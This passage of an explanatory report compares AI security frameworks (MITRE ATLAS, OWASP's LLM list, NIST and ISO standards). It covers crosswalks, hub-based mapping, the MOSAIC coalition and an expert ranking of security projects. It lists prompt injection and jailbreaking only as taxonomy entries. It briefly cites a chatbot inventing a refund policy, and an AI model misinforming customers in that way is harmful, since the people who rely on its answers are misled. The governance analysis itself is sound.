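The gaps in preparation and modalities aren't reasons to merge the two frameworks, because they follow from differences in purpose and scope. ATLAS describes a whole attack, including the stage when an attacker researches the target or obtains tools. The developers who use OWASP's list can't prevent some of that preparation, such as an attacker registering a web address. ATLAS also covers AI systems of all kinds, including face recognition, while OWASP's list covers systems built on language models.

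The OWASP categories that the ATLAS cases seldom illustrate are harder to interpret. Some may describe failures that need no attacker. A chatbot that invents a refund policy is producing misinformation, which OWASP ranks, but nobody attacked it, so the incident doesn't fit naturally in a catalogue of attacks. Other categories may be rare in ATLAS because victims don't report them, or because practitioners overrate the risk. We can't tell which explanation is right from the 52 cases, because they aren't a random sample of incidents. MITRE publishes cases that people submit or that its staff find instructive.

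The study also measures whether the frameworks cover the same problems, not whether they give the same advice. Two guides can both cover prompt injection but recommend different defences, which is what Lee's students complain about.

### How a crosswalk treats one entry

A crosswalk lets people keep several frameworks and move between them. OWASP published one on 1 September 2026 that takes 51 vulnerabilities from four source lists and covers 25 frameworks, including ATLAS, the EU AI Act, and NIST and ISO documents. OWASP suggests using it to find controls for a particular risk and to check for gaps in coverage.

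Each row lists one entry and its nearest equivalents in other frameworks. A constructed row for LLM01, OWASP's 2025 entry on prompt injection, shows how uneven these matches can be.

| Framework | Nearest entry | How well it matches LLM01 |
|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | AML.T0051, LLM Prompt Injection | Closely, but ATLAS gives jailbreaking its own number, AML.T0054, while LLM01 includes it |
| NIST's taxonomy | Separate classes for direct and indirect attacks | One OWASP entry covers both classes |
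| EU AI Act, Article 15(5) | Inputs designed to make the model err | Arguably in part, since the article doesn't name prompt injection |
| NIST SP 800-53 | AC-6, least privilege | AC-6 is a control that limits the damage, and it applies to every kind of account |

None of the four is an exact match, which limits how people can use the crosswalk. Suppose a bank has labelled 70 incidents as AML.T0051 and 30 as AML.T0054. It can convert all 100 to LLM01 for a report to its regulator. The regulator can't convert them back without rereading the incidents, because the LLM01 label doesn't show which were jailbreaks.

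A row is also misleading if it shows only that two entries are related. A company that limits its employees' accounts under AC-6 might look up LLM01, see AC-6 beside it and conclude that it has dealt with prompt injection, even though its chatbot can still email anyone. A good crosswalk therefore gives the type of match. NIST's 2024 guide to mapping documents lists five types: equal, subset, superset, overlapping and unrelated.

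### Upkeep, and what a common hub loses

Even a crosswalk from one set of risks takes a lot of checking. Fifty-one vulnerabilities and 25 frameworks make 1,275 combinations, many of which will be blank. At five minutes each, checking them all once would take about 106 hours. When OWASP revises the ten entries in its LLM list, as it did four weeks before releasing the crosswalk, 250 combinations may need rechecking. ATLAS changes every month. OWASP also announced the Agent Control Standard on the day it released the crosswalk, giving its volunteers another document to map.

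Mapping each of n frameworks directly to every other takes n(n − 1)/2 tables, because each framework pairs with n − 1 others and one table serves both members of a pair. Linking each framework once to a common hub takes n tables, so the work grows much more slowly as frameworks are added.

| Frameworks | Tables if mapped in pairs | Tables with a hub | Tables to recheck when one framework changes: pairs | The same with a hub |
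|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 10 | 45 | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| 25 | 300 | 25 | 24 | 1 |

If each of the 25 frameworks changes once a year, maintainers who map every pair of frameworks directly must make 600 checks a year, compared with 25 if they map each framework to a hub.

OWASP's crosswalk avoids the need for 300 tables by using OWASP's own risks as the hub. To get from ATLAS to an ISO standard, a reader can look for an OWASP risk that is mapped to both. But an ATLAS technique with no OWASP equivalent is left out, and Ogbanufe and Agrawal's results suggest that this happens to many techniques for preparing an attack.

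OpenCRE (short for "common requirement enumeration"), an open source OWASP project, instead links standards through a neutral set of topics. Each topic is a requirement, such as checking what users enter, and has links to the sections of different standards that deal with it. A standard's maintainers link their text to the topics, and readers can then find related sections in other standards. The OWASP AI Exchange has used OpenCRE to build a taxonomy that connects terms and controls across AI security standards. SANS Institute reported in April 2026 that a beta version was public.

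A hub is less precise than pairwise tables because its topics have to be broad enough for 25 frameworks to link to. Two sections can therefore share a topic without requiring the same thing. A path from one framework to another also uses two links, so if 90% of links are right and mistakes are independent, the path is right only 81% of the time. One wrong link affects the paths to all 24 other frameworks, while a mistake in a pairwise table affects only one. If the hub's editors split a topic, as MITRE split a tactic in ATT&CK, every framework linked to it needs checking.

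A sensible compromise is to use a hub to find related material and build direct tables only for pairs of frameworks that people rely on for audits or incident counts. For example, a European recruitment company might need an exact table mapping the draft cybersecurity standard to ISO/IEC 27090, but could manage with approximate links to other frameworks.

### MOSAIC

On 21 April 2026, several stewards met by invitation in Arlington, Virginia, and agreed to coordinate their work. The group called itself MOSAIC, for Multi-Organization Secure AI Coordination. Rob van der Veer of the OWASP AI Exchange led the meeting, and SANS co-hosted it. Fortune (2026), whose reporter attended, described rules that were "struggling to keep up" as companies connected AI to everything.

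MOSAIC lists eight founding initiatives: NIST, CoSAI, the Cloud Security Alliance, the SANS Institute, the Center for Internet Security, the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, and two OWASP projects, the AI Exchange and the GenAI Security Project. MITRE, which maintains ATLAS, is not among them, nor are ISO and ETSI, which publish the main international and European standards. MOSAIC does plan to align with ISO's AI committee, SC 42, according to its *News & announcements*.

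The rules place few demands on members, who stay fully independent, share information on GitHub and avoid new committees. In principle, any "mature initiative working seriously on AI security" may join. The group's first tasks were to set up a shared platform, agree on what "safety", "security" and "risk" mean, and write down how it would operate and grow.

The founders have described MOSAIC's purpose in different ways. Van der Veer told SANS that its job was to connect existing frameworks and "not to build another framework". But the Center for Internet Security's *MOSAIC Coalition Launches to Operationalize AI Security Standards and Reduce Industry Fragmentation* (2026) adds publishing best practices to MOSAIC's aims, which would give defenders another document to read.

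Van der Veer told the OWASP Foundation's board on 7 May, in *MOSAIC is coming to OWASP* (2026), that at worst MOSAIC would be a map of a few initiatives in a standard format, with a list of issues such as terminology. At best it would match experts with projects and help the field reach "one voice". He asked the board to speed up approval of the repository because he didn't want other members to start their own, and called this "OWASP's window of opportunity". The request makes sense, since rival repositories would defeat the purpose of a coordination project. It also shows why frameworks multiply. An organisation gains standing by hosting a project, so it has a reason to start one before somebody else does.

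MOSAIC's *Roadmap* set 1 August 2026 as the date for a charter that the member organisations, not just the people who attended, would agree to. The table compares the group's aims with its public record, which is most complete up to June.

| Aim | Public record |
|---|---|
| Shared platform | A GitHub repository and a website |
| Common definitions | In progress in June |
| Standard description of each initiative | In progress in June |
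| Work on identity for AI agents, convened by NIST | In progress in June |
| Charter | Due 1 August; no finished text appears to be public |
| Taxonomy linking standards | In beta since April, built by the AI Exchange |

The repository had no published releases in June. This is weak evidence of inactivity, because many projects that write documents never package a release on GitHub. But the project also appears not to have published an agreed definition, a completed map or a finished charter. So far, the results are closer to van der Veer's worst case than his best, though even the worst case would help newcomers learn who publishes what.

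There is also little sign that MOSAIC has slowed the growth of new efforts. NVIDIA launched the Open Secure AI Alliance three months after the Arlington meeting. In Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA's Open Secure AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names*, John Strand, who owns a security company, says that many such initiatives are trying to set industry standards before governments act. A group that only asks its members to exchange information can't change that motive. *Coalition Chaos*, a survey by the agent security vendor Zenity, counts six efforts to build shared frameworks, benchmarks and controls for AI, plus four led by public authorities.

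Even within OWASP, projects duplicate each other's work. The GenAI project released its crosswalk four months after the AI Exchange presented its OpenCRE taxonomy, and both connect AI security risks to many of the same kinds of standards. Both projects are founding members of MOSAIC. If they exchanged links, a volunteer who corrected one map could also correct the other, which would be a good early test of whether coordination saves work.

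MOSAIC also depends heavily on van der Veer. He co-founded OpenCRE, according to Software Improvement Group's *Rob van der Veer*, and works on the European and ISO security standards for AI. Through these roles, the group can reach standards bodies that haven't joined it, but several projects would suffer at once if he ran out of time.

### How experts ranked a resource hub

A resource hub that collects the best existing tools and guidance would be a more modest answer to fragmentation. Experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues, who published their method in July 2026, rated such a hub the most cost-effective project in AI security.

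They began with five interviews, from 30 invitations, and drew up a list of 60 possible projects. Fourteen experts then met for a workshop, seven from industry, four from government and three from civil society. They added ideas and rated each project's importance from 1 to 5. Seven other experts rated the effort each would take, and researchers counted the existing efforts on it. The team converted the importance ratings to a steeper scale, on which 1 to 5 became −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, and calculated:

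cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

| Project | Importance | Cost-effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| AI security resource hub | 8.75 | 2.29 |
| Specifications for top-tier red-teaming (simulated attacks) | 18.00 | 1.27 |
| AI security standards | 32.50 | 0.54 |
| Standard taxonomy and language | 15.20 | 0.51 |

The hub scored lowest on importance of the 20 projects with published full scores, but it ranked first because the experts thought it would be easy and the researchers found little existing work on it.

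The hub could also easily have missed first place. A top mark counts for 100, so if 12 of the 14 experts rated the hub, one of them could have supplied 8.3 of its 8.75 points. If that person had given it a 4, its cost-effectiveness would have fallen to about 0.33, outside the top ten. The count of existing efforts matters nearly as much. If the researchers counted none, adding one would halve the hub's cost-effectiveness to 1.15 and put it third. MOSAIC's map and OWASP's crosswalk now do part of the same job, so a new hub is probably worth less than the ranking suggests. Gekker and colleagues acknowledge that small groups and the steep scale make their results sensitive to individual ratings.

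Three of the researchers work for Irregular, a company that tests AI systems' security and helped to design the study, and two of them own shares in it. Another co-founded Watertight AI, which makes tools for overseeing agents. The researchers say that several recommendations, including those on red-teaming and security standards, could expand the market for Irregular's services. They don't include the hub among these, so there is less reason to suspect that this conflict of interest raised its rank. RAND, which employs several of the other researchers, had independent reviewers look for bias in the method and the recommendations.

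The advice on upkeep is more useful than the exact ranking. Gekker and colleagues recommend starting with one curator or a small team, linking to sources such as ATLAS instead of copying them, and choosing a few good resources over a complete list. Every entry should show when it was last reviewed, and the hub should mark outdated ones. Training courses and thorough tests of tools can wait until there is demand and enough staff. A crosswalk with 1,275 combinations is much more ambitious. Review dates would be especially valuable there because readers can't otherwise tell which edition of a framework a link refers to.

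They warn that standardising terminology too early "can suppress valuable diversity in approaches and thinking". They suggest concentrating on confusions that do real damage, such as those in laws, and keeping a glossary that records competing definitions where people disagree about substance. For example, the glossary could note that OWASP counts jailbreaking as prompt injection while ATLAS lists it separately. An analyst could then publish a prompt injection total under each definition, and neither steward would have to change its definition before the field knew which was more useful.
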